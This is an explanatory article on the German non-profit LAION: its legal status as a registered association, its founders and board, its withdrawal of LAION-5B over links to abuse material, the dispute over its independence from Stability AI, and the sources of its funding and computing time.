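# LAION's legal form, funding and independence

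## How LAION is organised and who runs it

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a German non-profit association that publishes open datasets and models for machine learning. It grew out of a group of hobbyists and researchers who met on the chat service Discord in 2021, and its postal address is in Hamburg. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, supplied training data for Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Stability AI also gave LAION computing time. LAION presents itself as independent of commercial AI companies, but some critics think it is too close to Stability AI. Its legal form matters to this dispute because it determines who can make decisions on LAION's behalf and how much of its finances outsiders can see.

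LAION-5B, from 2022, is a table of 5.85 billion rows. Each row holds a caption and a link to an image on the public web, but not the image itself. LAION's volunteers built the table by extracting image links, and the text that web pages attach to them, from Common Crawl, a non-profit's regularly updated copy of the web. They then downloaded the images and removed pairs that scored poorly on CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well an image and a text match.

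Robin Rombach and his colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures, on subsets of LAION-5B. The model came out in August 2022 with Stability AI's backing. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, had joined LAION's Discord chat and offered to pay for computing power, according to a Bloomberg report that Gulf News carried in April 2023.

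### What a registered association is

LAION is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*, or e.V.), the legal form that most German sports clubs, choirs and learned societies use. Under the Civil Code, the founders of an association agree on its articles and elect a board. Section 57 requires the articles to state the association's name, seat and purpose and the intention to register it. The board then applies to the local court, attaching the articles and the record of its own election. Under Section 56, the court should register the association only if it has at least seven members. Registration makes the association a legal person, able to hold a bank account, sign contracts and go to court under its own name. An association whose purpose is to run a business cannot register this way.

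The members' meeting has ultimate control. It elects the board, can dismiss it, and decides by a majority of the votes cast. Changing the articles takes three quarters of the votes, and changing the purpose takes the consent of every member. The board manages the association's affairs and represents it to outsiders, without pay unless the articles provide otherwise. Many of these rules are defaults that the articles may replace, so the Civil Code alone is not enough to establish how a particular association divides its powers. The articles cannot override Section 34, which bars a member from voting on a transaction between the association and that member. As worded, it does not cover a transaction with the member's employer, which is the more likely conflict in a research group whose members work for AI companies.

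Registration makes an association's constitution public, but not its finances. The register shows the name, the seat, the date of the articles, and the board members with their powers, and the board must report every change in who sits on it. Anyone may inspect the register and the documents on file. These include the founders' signatures on the articles, but no membership list or annual accounts. The board owes the accounts to the members. Associations must also identify themselves in an imprint on their websites. The model imprint from VIBSS, an advice service for sports clubs, includes the board and the register court, and VIBSS warns that omitting this information can bring a fine of up to €50,000.

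Charitable status (*Gemeinnützigkeit*) is separate from registration, and an association can be registered without it. The tax office grants it under Sections 51 to 68 of the Fiscal Code to bodies that serve the public good, including by supporting science and research. For example, the *Impressum* (imprint) of Förderverein Freunde und Förderer des AIP, a friends' association for an astrophysics institute in Potsdam, lists the association's entry number at the Potsdam local court separately from the Potsdam tax office's finding that it meets the requirements of the Fiscal Code.

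The limits on how LAION uses its money come mostly from its charitable tax status. A registered association may run a surplus, and the Civil Code places few limits on how it uses that surplus. Section 55 of the Fiscal Code is much stricter. A charitable body may spend its funds only on the purposes in its articles, and may not pay its members a share of profits or pay anyone disproportionately. It must spend what it receives within two years after the year of receipt, apart from permitted reserves and an exemption for small bodies. If it dissolves, its assets must still be used for charitable purposes. These rules allow salaries and a large gift from a single company.

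Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from tax, up to 20 percent of their income or, alternatively, 0.4 percent of turnover and wages combined, under Section 10b of the Income Tax Act. According to Bundesportal, the federal government's service website, the donor needs a receipt from the recipient on an official form. The tax office can examine a charity's records, but tax secrecy keeps them from everyone else. Since 2024, under Section 60b of the Fiscal Code, the Federal Central Tax Office has kept a public register of the bodies entitled to issue these receipts. LAION has described itself in court as a charitable association. An entry in the register would confirm that the tax office agrees, but would not show who had given LAION money.

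### From a chat group to a founding meeting

LAION began as a response to DALL-E, the image generator that OpenAI announced in January 2021 without releasing the model or its training data. Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg, asked on several Discord servers what it would take to build an open equivalent. In an interview with ML Conference, he says that what was missing was mainly data. That spring he wrote a rough program that ran on Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's machines, and looked for helpers. One of them, a 15-year-old, wrote a server that split the work into small jobs. Each job extracted the image-text pairs from about a gigabyte of web data and uploaded them.

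The group ran about 50 Colab sessions at once and had 3 million pairs within a few weeks. People on the server then began to lend computing resources, such as idle virtual machines from work or a spare graphics card at home. After three months the group had 413 million pairs, which became the first dataset, LAION-400M. According to Schuhmann, about 100 people were involved by then, most of whom knew each other only by alias, and he proposed an association so that the group could have a bank account. He had some experience with this from making tutorials on how to start an independent school.

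Schuhmann recalls that the association was founded because of LAION-400M's success. However, LG Hamburg (2024), the Hamburg Regional Court's judgment in a photographer's copyright suit against LAION, dates the founding meeting to 7 July 2021, before LAION announced LAION-400M on 20 August. He presumably means the success of the crawl rather than the release. The founding date has some legal weight because the court also recorded that the work on the larger dataset took place afterwards, in the second half of 2021, which made it the association's work rather than that of a loose group of Discord users.

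LAION submitted its articles to the court and said they commit the association to research. It described its task as developing self-learning algorithms and making them available to the general public. The photographer objected that the articles mention only *promoting* research, not conducting it. He also questioned whether the document was the valid version and whether the association was registered when it copied his picture. The judges gave the date of the founding meeting but decided the case without giving a registration date. LAION won at first instance and on appeal, and HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice.

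LAION has little physical presence, though its data has spread widely. Its *Privacy Policy* gives a street address in Hamburg. In 2023, a Bloomberg reporter visited Schuhmann at home on the edge of the city and found the name LAION written in pencil on the mailbox.

### Founders, members and the board

The two published lists of LAION's founders do not match. Falling Walls' *LAION*, a profile from the Berlin science foundation that gave LAION an award in 2023, names seven founding members: Schuhmann, Jenia Jitsev, Richard Vencu, Romain Beaumont, Mehdi Cherti, Jan Ebert and Robert Kaczmarczyk. Seven is the number the Civil Code requires. LAION's *The network*, the current team page, leaves out Ebert and adds two programmers, Theo Coombes and Aarush Katta. The first list may follow the signatures on the articles, while the second credits early work. The founding documents in the register would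 settle the question.

It is less clear who sits on the board now. Schuhmann confirmed to ML Conference, in early 2023 or before, that he was chairman. The team page lists him as "Organizational Lead", with Jitsev as scientific lead, Vencu as engineering lead and Kaczmarczyk as lead for community, medical and operational matters, but these are working titles, and the page does not list the board members. The best recent evidence is LAION's *Gender Equality Plan Declaration* (2026), which Schuhmann, Jitsev and Kaczmarczyk adopted on 1 March 2026. It makes "the chairpersons" responsible for carrying out the plan until LAION designates someone else. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, requires research organisations that apply for its grants to have such a plan, signed by top management. So it seems likely that these three are the board, or at least the members of it who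 can bind the association. However, the declaration does not identify them as the board, and others may also sit on it. An extract from the register would give the names.

A "member" of LAION can be someone on its Discord server or a member of the legal association. The server had more than 25,000 members in 2023, as Falling Walls reported from LAION's own account. Anyone can join it, suggest a project and recruit people to work on it, and a moderator may give the project its own channel. Joining the server does not give a person a vote. Under the Civil Code, the votes belong to the members of the association, which admits them according to its articles. The number of these members is not public, but the team page lists 21 people, of whom 18 are labelled founder, founding member or member and three are labelled "research contributors". If those labels correspond to legal membership, fewer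 than 20 people elect the board.

The core team also controls access to scarce computing power. When Stability AI let LAION use idle processors on its cluster, Schuhmann said, access went to members the core team had approved. Anyone can contribute to LAION and use its results, but that does not make its governance open. Schuhmann plays down the legal entity, calling it "a small non-profit association that doesn't actually do anything". That may describe the daily work, since the projects run on Discord and in university labs, but it understates the responsibility of the association, which holds the bank account and was the defendant in the Hamburg suit.

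### Unpaid work and paid jobs elsewhere

Schuhmann says LAION does not pay him, and he told Bloomberg he had turned down job offers from companies to keep the project independent. LAION told the Hamburg court that the team members with jobs at technology companies volunteered for the association and had to earn their living elsewhere. The photographer disputed that the board and members were unpaid. The court did not have to resolve this, because it found LAION's purpose non-commercial on the ground that the dataset was free to all.

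Members' jobs elsewhere are part of how LAION works, because an employer that lets an unpaid organiser count the research as part of the job is in effect paying LAION's staff. Four people on the team page, Jitsev, Cherti, Marianna Nezhurina and Gijs Wijngaard, belong to a laboratory that Jitsev leads at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a public research facility in western Germany. In Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), an interview that the centre first published as a press release, Cherti explains that they used their expertise to bring LAION's volunteers onto Jülich's machines. Other members are professors in Montreal, Stanford and Tokyo, and some have worked for AI companies, including Stability AI.

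Newer releases involve more academic collaboration. LAION's *News & releases* credits twelve authors with LAION-BVD, an open video dataset, and only five of them are on the team page. It is unclear whether the association itself now employs anyone. The team page lists roles and, for many people, outside posts, but identifies nobody as an employee. The 2026 plan promises equality in "recruitment, retention, and career progression", but that is standard wording for such plans and weak evidence that the association has paid staff.

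### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION, a largely volunteer body, took its LAION-5B dataset offline on 19 December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside experts had validated 1,008 instances, 404 Media reported. Stanford published the findings the next day. In its later account (LAION, 2024), LAION complains that it heard of them from the press and not from Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or even months.

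The repair took eight months and depended on outside help. LAION did not want to open the suspect links, so it used hashes, short codes that identify a file or web address without showing its contents. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied some 3,000 more. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images, which it had from early 2023, when the concern was that someone might slip altered images into the dataset. It found and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead by then. LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs on 30 August 2024. Users have to state their affiliation before downloading it.

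LAION acted quickly once it knew of the abuse material, but its earlier checks were weak. It had run automated filters before the original release, but in April 2023 Schuhmann told Bloomberg that he was unaware of any child nudity in the data and had not reviewed it in great depth. LAION already had hashes of its images by then, so comparing them with the child-protection lists was technically possible months before Stanford's report. LAION now recommends such lists to anyone who builds a dataset from the web, because it considers filters alone too unreliable. It also says that, as a non-profit with "limited resources", it cannot clean up the public web single-handedly. Thiel objected to the release itself. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes him as saying that a scrape of the entire internet should have stayed within a research operation,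 "if anything", and that nobody should have open-sourced it without far more rigorous attention.

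## The case that LAION is independent and the case that it is not

LAION's claim to independence begins with its founders' stated reason for starting it. Image generators learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and in early 2021 only a few companies had collections that large. Schuhmann told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Gulf News, that DALL-E immediately made him worry about what would happen if "one, two or three companies" held the technology.

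*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, compares the amount of training data held by companies with the amount available to the public. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, and Google had trained a similar model, BASIC, on 6.6 billion, but neither company published its data. The largest public collection had about 100 million pairs, of which an earlier clean-up had kept only 15 million. The LAION-5B dataset has 2.3 billion pairs in English alone. The paper objects that research had "pooled into a small number of industrial research labs", where outsiders could not check it.

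### Free data, unpaid work and a gift without strings

LAION gives away the dataset, the software that built it and the models it trains. Its team trained its own versions of CLIP on 400 million of the image-text pairs, and these matched or came close to OpenAI's. Other researchers could therefore study this kind of model without relying on OpenAI's data. LAION told the Falling Walls foundation that it also wants policies that "prevent monopolistic control over AI". That aim gives it a reason to avoid depending on any single company. As evidence that it does, Schuhmann cites his unpaid work and the company jobs he turned down so that LAION would "stay independent".

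LAION's supporters can also argue that Stability AI's help did not compromise its independence. According to Gulf News, Mostaque offered to cover computing costs "no strings attached". The volunteers thought he was a crank until they got access to cloud graphics processors about four weeks later. By then they already had a working method. Even the artists who later sued Stability AI say its funding came some time after LAION-400M was released, so by their account the company did not help make the first dataset.

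LAION has also proposed a way to stop depending on companies for compute. In 2023, while the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* asked the EU to build large, publicly overseen supercomputing facilities for AI research. Researchers from across Europe could use them to study open models at full scale and test the riskiest systems behind strong security controls. The letter also asked for lighter treatment of open-source research and for rules in proportion to risk. LAION argued that without open research, Europe would depend on "a handful of foreign and proprietary firms" for essential technology.

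The letter is some evidence that LAION is independent, because an organisation content to live on one company's gifts would have little reason to ask for a public alternative. But it was not purely a plea from academia, since the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies, supported it. Lighter rules for open models would also have suited Stability AI. Robin Rombach signed as a doctoral candidate in Munich, but by then he also worked for Stability AI. He had joined as head of research in autumn 2022, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court of Justice's judgment on the photo agency's suit against the company.

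### The "data laundering" argument

The best-known criticism comes from Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, who published an essay on "AI data laundering" on his blog, Waxy, in 2022. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) reproduces its central passage. Baio argues that companies can "avoid accountability and potential legal liability" by leaving data collection and training to non-commercial bodies. He thought it was unclear whether training on copyrighted work was infringement, but that infringement was harder to argue if the data collection and training took place in a non-commercial setting.

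Applied to LAION, the argument is that a company that wants billions of captioned pictures would be copying other people's work for profit if it gathered them itself, but it can support a non-profit instead. The non-profit does the copying and publishes the list of links. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act, the research exception, lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for automated analysis without permission. The company then uses the finished list to train a product. This requires no secret agreement or bad faith on the non-profit's part, so statements about LAION's motives do little to answer the argument.

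The latitude is valuable because hardly anyone could build such a dataset from licensed pictures. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01 percent of the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B, or under 600,000, carry a clear licence for unrestricted use. They also found that keeping only those images would badly skew what the dataset depicts.

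Defenders reply that the company still has to do its own copying. LAION-5B contains links, so anyone who trains on it must download the pictures again, as both sides accepted in the English case. LAION's research exception does not cover that download. In *LAION vs Kneschke* (2024), Paul Keller of Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, concludes that the photographer who sued LAION in Hamburg chose the wrong defendant and would have had a better chance against Stability AI. On this view there is no laundering, because Stability AI faces the same legal risk as if it had compiled the links itself.

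This is a good reply on data collection, but Baio's argument also covers training. Rombach's university research group, CompVis, trained the first Stable Diffusion on cloud servers that Stability AI paid for, and the model appeared on the group's own download pages. When Getty Images sued in London, Stability AI argued that CompVis, not the company, had made the first versions available on those pages. Getty accepted that if this was right, its remaining copyright claim over those versions would fail. So by 2025 Stability AI was relying in court on much the same division of labour that Baio had described three years earlier, although the non-commercial partner it pointed to was a university group, not LAION.

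More recently, *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open-source generative AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as proprietary AI. It also rejects the claim that open-source AI breaks up oligopolies, a goal close to LAION's founding purpose. Atkinson would keep a narrow safe harbour for "bona fide, non-commercial research" that meets strict criteria. LAION would presumably say that this describes its work. Someone who accepts the data laundering argument would ask whether research is still non-commercial when a company pays for it and then builds a product on it.

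### What the lawsuits allege

The earliest and boldest claim that LAION is not independent dates from January 2023, when the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and two other companies in California. Their complaint, an exhibit in Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023), alleges that Stability AI paid LAION to create LAION-5B because it needed more training images for Stable Diffusion. It adds, "The only reason LAION-5B exists is because Stability paid for it". The artists also alleged that the company paid for LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of the pictures that testers of Stable Diffusion had rated most attractive.

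LAION's people give a different account. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that even a group with perhaps $10,000 in donations could gather such data. If that is true, LAION-5B did not need a rich sponsor. The *LAION-5B* paper describes the aesthetic subset as compiled "within LAION" and selected by a simple model built on CLIP. That description does not rule out outside payment, but it does not mention any.

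Ten months later, the artists softened their claim. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023) by Andersen, McKernan, Ortiz and others alleges that Stability AI "funded" the creation of LAION-5B and "sponsored" OpenCLIP, LAION's open version of CLIP. Its account of LAION no longer includes the claim that the dataset exists only because of the company's money. It adds statements by Mostaque. In March 2022 he called himself "the biggest backer of LAION", and in August, the month Stable Diffusion came out, he wrote "I funded LAION". After the artists sued, he wrote that the company had "no influence on CompVis or LAION" and had funded neither.

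Mostaque had something to gain from each statement. In 2022, taking credit for funding LAION helped Stability AI, a young company that wanted to look central to open AI. By 2023 the company was a defendant, and denying the funding helped its case. His statements cannot establish what he paid for, but they make it hard for Stability AI to argue that the artists invented the funding claim.

Getty Images (2025) alleges that LAION "works in conjunction with and is sponsored by Stability AI". Getty filed this complaint in California after dropping an earlier suit in Delaware. The complaint also alleges, "upon information and belief", that Stability AI supplied money and a large amount of compute for building the datasets as part of an "infringing scheme". The phrase "upon information and belief" means that Getty believes the allegation but has no direct knowledge that it is true. Neither Getty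 nor the artists sued LAION.

These are still allegations. Manatt's *Artists’ Amended Complaint Against Generative AI Companies Passes Key Hurdles* (2024) reports that Judge William Orrick let the artists' main copyright claims go ahead in August 2024. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In the Getty case, AI Law Wiki's *Getty Images v Stability AI* records a hearing in April 2026 on Stability AI's motion to dismiss.

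In the English case, Stability AI admitted that it had donated hosting to LAION, in the form of access to its cluster on Amazon's cloud, at or around the time LAION announced LAION-5B on 31 March 2022. That admission is narrower than the American plaintiffs' allegation that Stability paid for the collection of the dataset in the months before the release.

Getty also argued in London that Stability AI would never have given CompVis computing power unless the group was working on the company's behalf or for its benefit. Stability AI answered that the investment was speculative, with no sign of any return except "goodwill". Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Getty's pleading alone gave no real basis for finding Stability AI directly responsible for developing the model. Her caution is relevant here because critics of LAION also infer a purpose from a gift. But she was deciding legal liability,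 and she noted that even commissioning the work would not have made Stability AI directly liable. Her ruling leaves open whether the gift came with an understanding about its use.

LAION's defenders can also answer the charge that it was collecting data for a company's product by pointing to a warning in the LAION-5B paper. The team "strongly recommend" using the dataset only for academic research and advise against putting it into deployed systems without carefully studying the resulting models. The artists suing Stability AI and other defendants quote this warning and accuse them of ignoring it. The warning helps LAION somewhat, because a supplier working to a company's order would be unlikely to advise against the company's intended use. But it was only advice, and the same paper presents Stable Diffusion as proof of what the dataset can do.

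### Where the two sides part

The artists and LAION agree that Stability AI helped LAION, that LAION published the data, and that Stable Diffusion used it. They disagree about whether Stability AI paid for the dataset, as the artists say, or made a gift to a project that was already under way, as LAION says. Which view is right depends largely on what the company gave and when.

They also disagree about whether Stability AI could direct LAION or got its results before others did. In the passages on LAION in their complaints, neither the artists nor Getty alleges that Stability AI had a vote in the association, chose what went into LAION-5B or received it early. "Paid to create" implies some direction, and "works in conjunction with" implies closeness, but neither phrase describes a mechanism for control or early access.

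Getty's evidence in London shows how close LAION and Stability AI were. In a chat two weeks before the public release of Stable Diffusion, Schuhmann asked whether the announcement would present the model as a "cooperative" effort of Stability AI, LAION, CompVis and EleutherAI, another open research group. He also suggested a joint video to answer controversial questions. He was behaving like a partner in the launch. But the dataset had been public for more than four months by then, so the chat tells us little about who shaped the dataset.

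The last disagreement is over the free release of LAION's datasets. LAION's defenders say that a company cannot have bought a dataset that everyone can download, and they can point to Google, which has acknowledged using LAION's data for its image generators Imagen and Parti. This is a strong answer to the charge that Stability AI gained an advantage over its rivals, provided Stability did not see the data before they did. The Google example is a little weaker because the artists' charge concerns LAION-5B, and the *LAION-5B* paper says Google trained Imagen on part of the earlier LAION-400M.

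Free release does not answer the data laundering argument, because the argument does not depend on Stability AI having exclusive access to the data. A company in its position needs someone else to have collected the data, and it loses little if Google, which could build its own collection anyway, has the same list. Free release even helps the arrangement work, since the Hamburg court treated LAION's purpose as non-commercial because the dataset was free to all. The list is also more useful to those with the computing power to train on it. LAION's own team writes that training on this scale requires supercomputers or large clusters, which Stability AI had and most of LAION's volunteers did not.

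Openness is a stronger answer to Baio's complaint about accountability. Open Future points out that publishing the data let artists find their work in it and sue, and let researchers find the abuse material. Without publication, the Hamburg photographer would not have known that his picture was in the dataset. According to the plaintiffs' filings, the artists used public search sites to confirm that their pictures were in the datasets, and Getty counted more than 12 million links to its images. Companies that train on private collections do not face this kind of inspection.

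The benefit has proved fragile, though. Tech Policy Press' *LAION5B, Stable Diffusion and the Original Sin of Generative AI* describes how several sites that had let people search LAION's data took their tools down within two weeks of Stanford's report on the abuse material, so artists could no longer check whether the data included their work. LAION has since put a cleaned version of the links back online, but an illustrator still can't look for her pictures among the 5.5 billion rows unless someone runs a search tool.

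## Who has paid for LAION's work

Most of the recorded support for LAION has been in-kind, meaning computing time, storage or access to data rather than money. It came from AI companies, a public supercomputing centre and LAION's volunteers. Only one of the companies' early gifts has a published value, about $10,000 of computing, and descriptions of that gift conflict.

Few people have described LAION's early funding. Schuhmann and colleagues thanked their sponsors when they announced LAION-5B on 31 March 2022, and again in their October paper, which comes with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and purpose. The other main account is Schuhmann's interview with Bloomberg. The Japan Times (2023) and Gulf News both carried that interview, so they count as one source.

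| Donor | What the donor gave | When and for what | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | One donation, amount unpublished | 2021 | Gulf News |
| Hugging Face | Money, compute and hosting | By October 2022, for LAION-5B and its subsets | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| doodlebot | Compute | By March 2022, to produce LAION-5B | Schuhmann and colleagues |
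| Emad Mostaque | Cloud processors worth $9,000 to $10,000 | Some time after Hugging Face's donation | Gulf News |
| Mostaque and Stability AI | Money, compute and hosting | By October 2022, for open datasets and models | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| The Eye, a web archive | Storage for a copy of the dataset and its search data | From March 2022 | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| Gauss Centre for Supercomputing and the Jülich centre | Computing time and storage | By October 2022, to train CLIP models | Schuhmann and colleagues |
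| Members of the Discord server | Time on their own computers | From 2021, to collect and filter data | Schuhmann and colleagues |

### Conflicting accounts of the early gifts

Bloomberg describes Hugging Face's gift as a one-off, but in the paper, Schuhmann and colleagues thank Hugging Face and Stability AI for "continuous financial support". Both can be true if Hugging Face gave cash once and then kept storing LAION's data for free. But the paper's closing credits list Hugging Face's "financial and computing support" separately from its hosting, so it may have given money again in 2022.

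doodlebot is harder to place. LAION thanked it in March 2022, alongside Hugging Face and Stability AI, for computing resources "to produce this dataset". By October it had dropped out of the acknowledgements. The datasheet asks who funded the creation of the dataset, and Schuhmann and colleagues answered that Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored the work. Perhaps doodlebot's share was small, or perhaps somebody forgot it. The datasheet also leaves out the Gauss Centre, but there the explanation is simple. The Gauss Centre's computing time went into training models on the data, and the question was about the data.

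The accounts of Stability AI's support differ more. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that the group got access to cloud graphics processors (GPUs) that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. *LAION Roars*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a donation of that amount, which helped cover server fees along with crowdfunding and Hugging Face's gift. Schuhmann described the use of machines, not a payment, so the article probably paraphrased him loosely.

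That does not prove that Stability AI gave no cash. In October 2022, Schuhmann and colleagues credited "Emad Mostaque (Stability AI)" with both "financial and computation support". This was three months before the artists sued, when nobody at LAION had an obvious reason to exaggerate or understate the support, so the credit is better evidence than Mostaque's statements. It is hard to reconcile with his later claim that the company had not funded LAION, and with the artists' claim in their first complaint that Stability AI's money is the only reason LAION-5B exists. LAION also thanked two other sponsors for helping to produce the dataset.

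The Bloomberg article contains a second figure of $10,000, the donor budget that Schuhmann thought was enough to collect the data. The article does not make clear whether he meant the value of Mostaque's processors or a separate sum of cash that included Hugging Face's donation. If he meant the processors, Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, supplied nearly the whole budget. If he meant a separate sum, Mostaque's share could be half of the total or less, depending on what else LAION left out of the figure.

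A gift can only have paid for work that was still to be done, so its timing matters too. According to the datasheet, the team filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022. Stability AI's admission in the English case covers only hosting around the time of the release. LAION's thanks for help in producing the dataset seem to cover more, but the two may describe the same thing, since a lot of work came after the filtering. The team downloaded the images again, which took ten machines a week. It then spent another week computing embeddings, numerical summaries that make the images searchable, on 32 Nvidia A100 processors. LAION did not say whose processors these were.

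One LAION model is better evidence of the date. Clayton Mullis, a LAION programmer, fine-tuned OpenAI's image generator GLIDE on LAION's data so that it could depict people again. He trained the first version, LAIONIDE-v1, on a single gaming graphics card, and the second on eight A100 processors from Stability AI. The announcement of 31 March links to samples from the third version, which he built on the second. LAION has edited the page since, but unless it added the link later, it was already using Stability AI's processors before the dataset came out, though to train a model on finished data rather than to collect the data.

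### The cost of collecting and the cost of training

Schuhmann and colleagues collected LAION-5B using mostly cheap machines. They used about 300 small cloud servers, each with two virtual processors and one gigabyte of memory. Each server could process 10,000 image links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that speed, 50 billion candidate images need roughly 0.8 to 1.25 million server hours, which matches 300 servers running for the five months the team reports.

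The next step was to score each image against its caption with CLIP, which needs a GPU. The team gives a speed of 1,800 images per second for the small CLIP model it used. At that speed, one GPU would take about 7,700 hours to score 50 billion images. Two GPUs running continuously could do it in about five months, and the datasheet mentions only a "few GPU nodes".

If a small server cost one cent an hour, the downloads alone would have used up Schuhmann's $10,000. His figure is believable if the servers cost less than that, or if he left out the computing that sponsors and volunteers gave for free. A full bill in the low tens of thousands of dollars seems more likely, not counting unpaid labour. Hugging Face or a few well-off individuals could have covered that amount. On this point, these estimates support LAION's account over the artists'.

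The LAION-5B paper reports five runs that trained LAION's own versions of CLIP on the data. The smallest used 128 A100 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 4,600 GPU hours, and the largest used 400 for 88 hours, or 35,200 GPU hours. The five runs took about 87,700 GPU hours in total, more than ten times the estimate for scoring the entire dataset. The team trained the models on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer at Jülich. The Gauss Centre, an association of Germany's three national supercomputing centres, provided the computing time, so German public money paid for it.

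These were modest runs by the standards of the field. Mehdi Cherti of Jülich told Helmholtz that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, quickly takes 300,000 GPU hours or more even at a comparatively small scale. A single GPU would need over 34 years. Cherti was giving a general figure, not one for a particular LAION model. At an illustrative price of one dollar per GPU hour, 300,000 hours would cost $300,000, and a gift of $10,000 would cover about 3 percent of that. The five CLIP runs at Jülich would have cost nearly $88,000 at the same rate.

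Stability AI's support was worth more than $10,000, since Schuhmann's figure covers only the first access that Mostaque arranged. The company later let LAION's members use idle processors on its own cluster. LAION's slides for the NeurIPS conference in 2022 name two clusters of about 4,000 A100s each, one at Jülich and the other at Stability AI. If a cluster of that size were idle for a day, it could provide about 96,000 GPU hours, more than all five CLIP runs in the paper used.

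The biggest gap in the funding record is how many of those hours LAION's members used. The paper links Jülich to the CLIP models and Stability AI to LAIONIDE-v2, but it gives no total for either cluster. Any total should exclude the computing that Stability AI bought for the first Stable Diffusion, because it went to Rombach's university group.

Stability AI may also have supported LAION through salaries. Gulf News reports that Mostaque hired two of LAION's researchers when he launched the company, and any paid time they spent on LAION's projects may have been worth more than the first cloud access. Jülich also supports LAION through salaries but, unlike Stability AI, it is a public research centre with no product to sell.

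### Crowdfunding

Small donors have contributed little cash to LAION. In *Democratize Artificial Intelligence*, a LAION crowdfunding appeal on GoFundMe, Schuhmann asked for money to build open datasets and models and to run workshops. Four months after the first donation, of €50, the page showed no others. The appeal is undated, but it puts LAION's Discord community at over 24,000 members, slightly below the figure that Falling Walls reported in 2023, so it probably came after LAION-5B and is not the crowdfunding that *LAION Roars* credits with covering server fees for the dataset.

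The low response is a little surprising for a group with so many followers. LAION may have hardly advertised the appeal, or people who were happy to lend a graphics card may have seen less reason to send money. Donations at that level could not have replaced a corporate sponsor.

### Public grants and new partners

The acknowledgements in *LAION-BVD*, the 2026 paper on LAION's video dataset (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues), are very different. They do not mention Stability AI, but list six grants from the German research ministry, several more from the German Research Foundation, and EU funding through the ELLIOT, OpenEuroLLM, LLMs4EU and MINERVA projects. The computing time came from public supercomputers at Jülich and from LEONARDO in Italy.

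Hardly any of this support went to LAION by name. The paper credits the EU funding to four authors: Matthias Bethge, who works in Tübingen, and Nezhurina, Cherti and Jitsev, who belong to both LAION and Jülich. The money most likely went to their employers. The acknowledgements name LAION as the recipient of only one gift, free public storage from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had first donated five years earlier, which makes it the longest-standing company donor on record.

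LAION's funding can be hard to tell from its members' funding, as in the case of the ELLIOT project. According to CISPA, a German research centre that takes part, ELLIOT has a €25 million grant from Horizon Europe for 30 organisations over four years. CSC, Finland's scientific computing centre, describes the consortium as rooted in two research communities, one of them LAION, but this does not establish that LAION is one of the 30 organisations or has its own budget. An even split would give each organisation about €830,000, many times the value of any private gift to LAION with a published figure.

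Tübingen AI Center's *Open-Source Large Language Models for Transparent AI in Europe* similarly lists LAION among the open-source communities cooperating with OpenEuroLLM, an EU project to build open language models. This suggests that LAION is more likely an outside collaborator than a grant holder. LAION's gender equality plan shows that it wanted to be eligible for Horizon Europe money, but not that it received any.

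The largest award with LAION's name on it is computing time on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale* lists the award as 4.56 million "node hours" over twelve months from March 2026, but the unit should probably be GPU hours. A node holds several GPUs, and the researchers plan to use about 2.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic training data and 1.7 million to test it, which adds up to nearly the same number. Even in GPU hours, the award is about fifty times the computing time of the five CLIP runs of 2022, and the processors are faster.

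Despite the project's title, its principal investigator is Robin Rombach, and LAION does not lead it. Rombach led the work on Stable Diffusion and now works for Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators. The team includes LAION's members and researchers from Jülich, several other institutes and a few more companies, and it promises to release all the data and models openly. So public money has replaced Stability AI's cluster, but LAION's members still share a large computing budget with a commercial image-model developer.

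In its post on the release of the video dataset, LAION thanks another company, Grass, for "access to its data infrastructure". Grass is a web-scraping network. Its browser extension collects web data through people's unused home bandwidth and rewards them for it, according to Blockworks' *Wynd Network raises $3.5M from Polychain, Tribe and more*. Venture capital firms paid for Grass's development. Andrej Radonjic, who co-wrote the paper, lists his affiliation as Wynd Labs, and Business Wire's *Grass and Inference Launch Video Annotation Model Outperforming Claude 4* identifies him as the company's chief executive.

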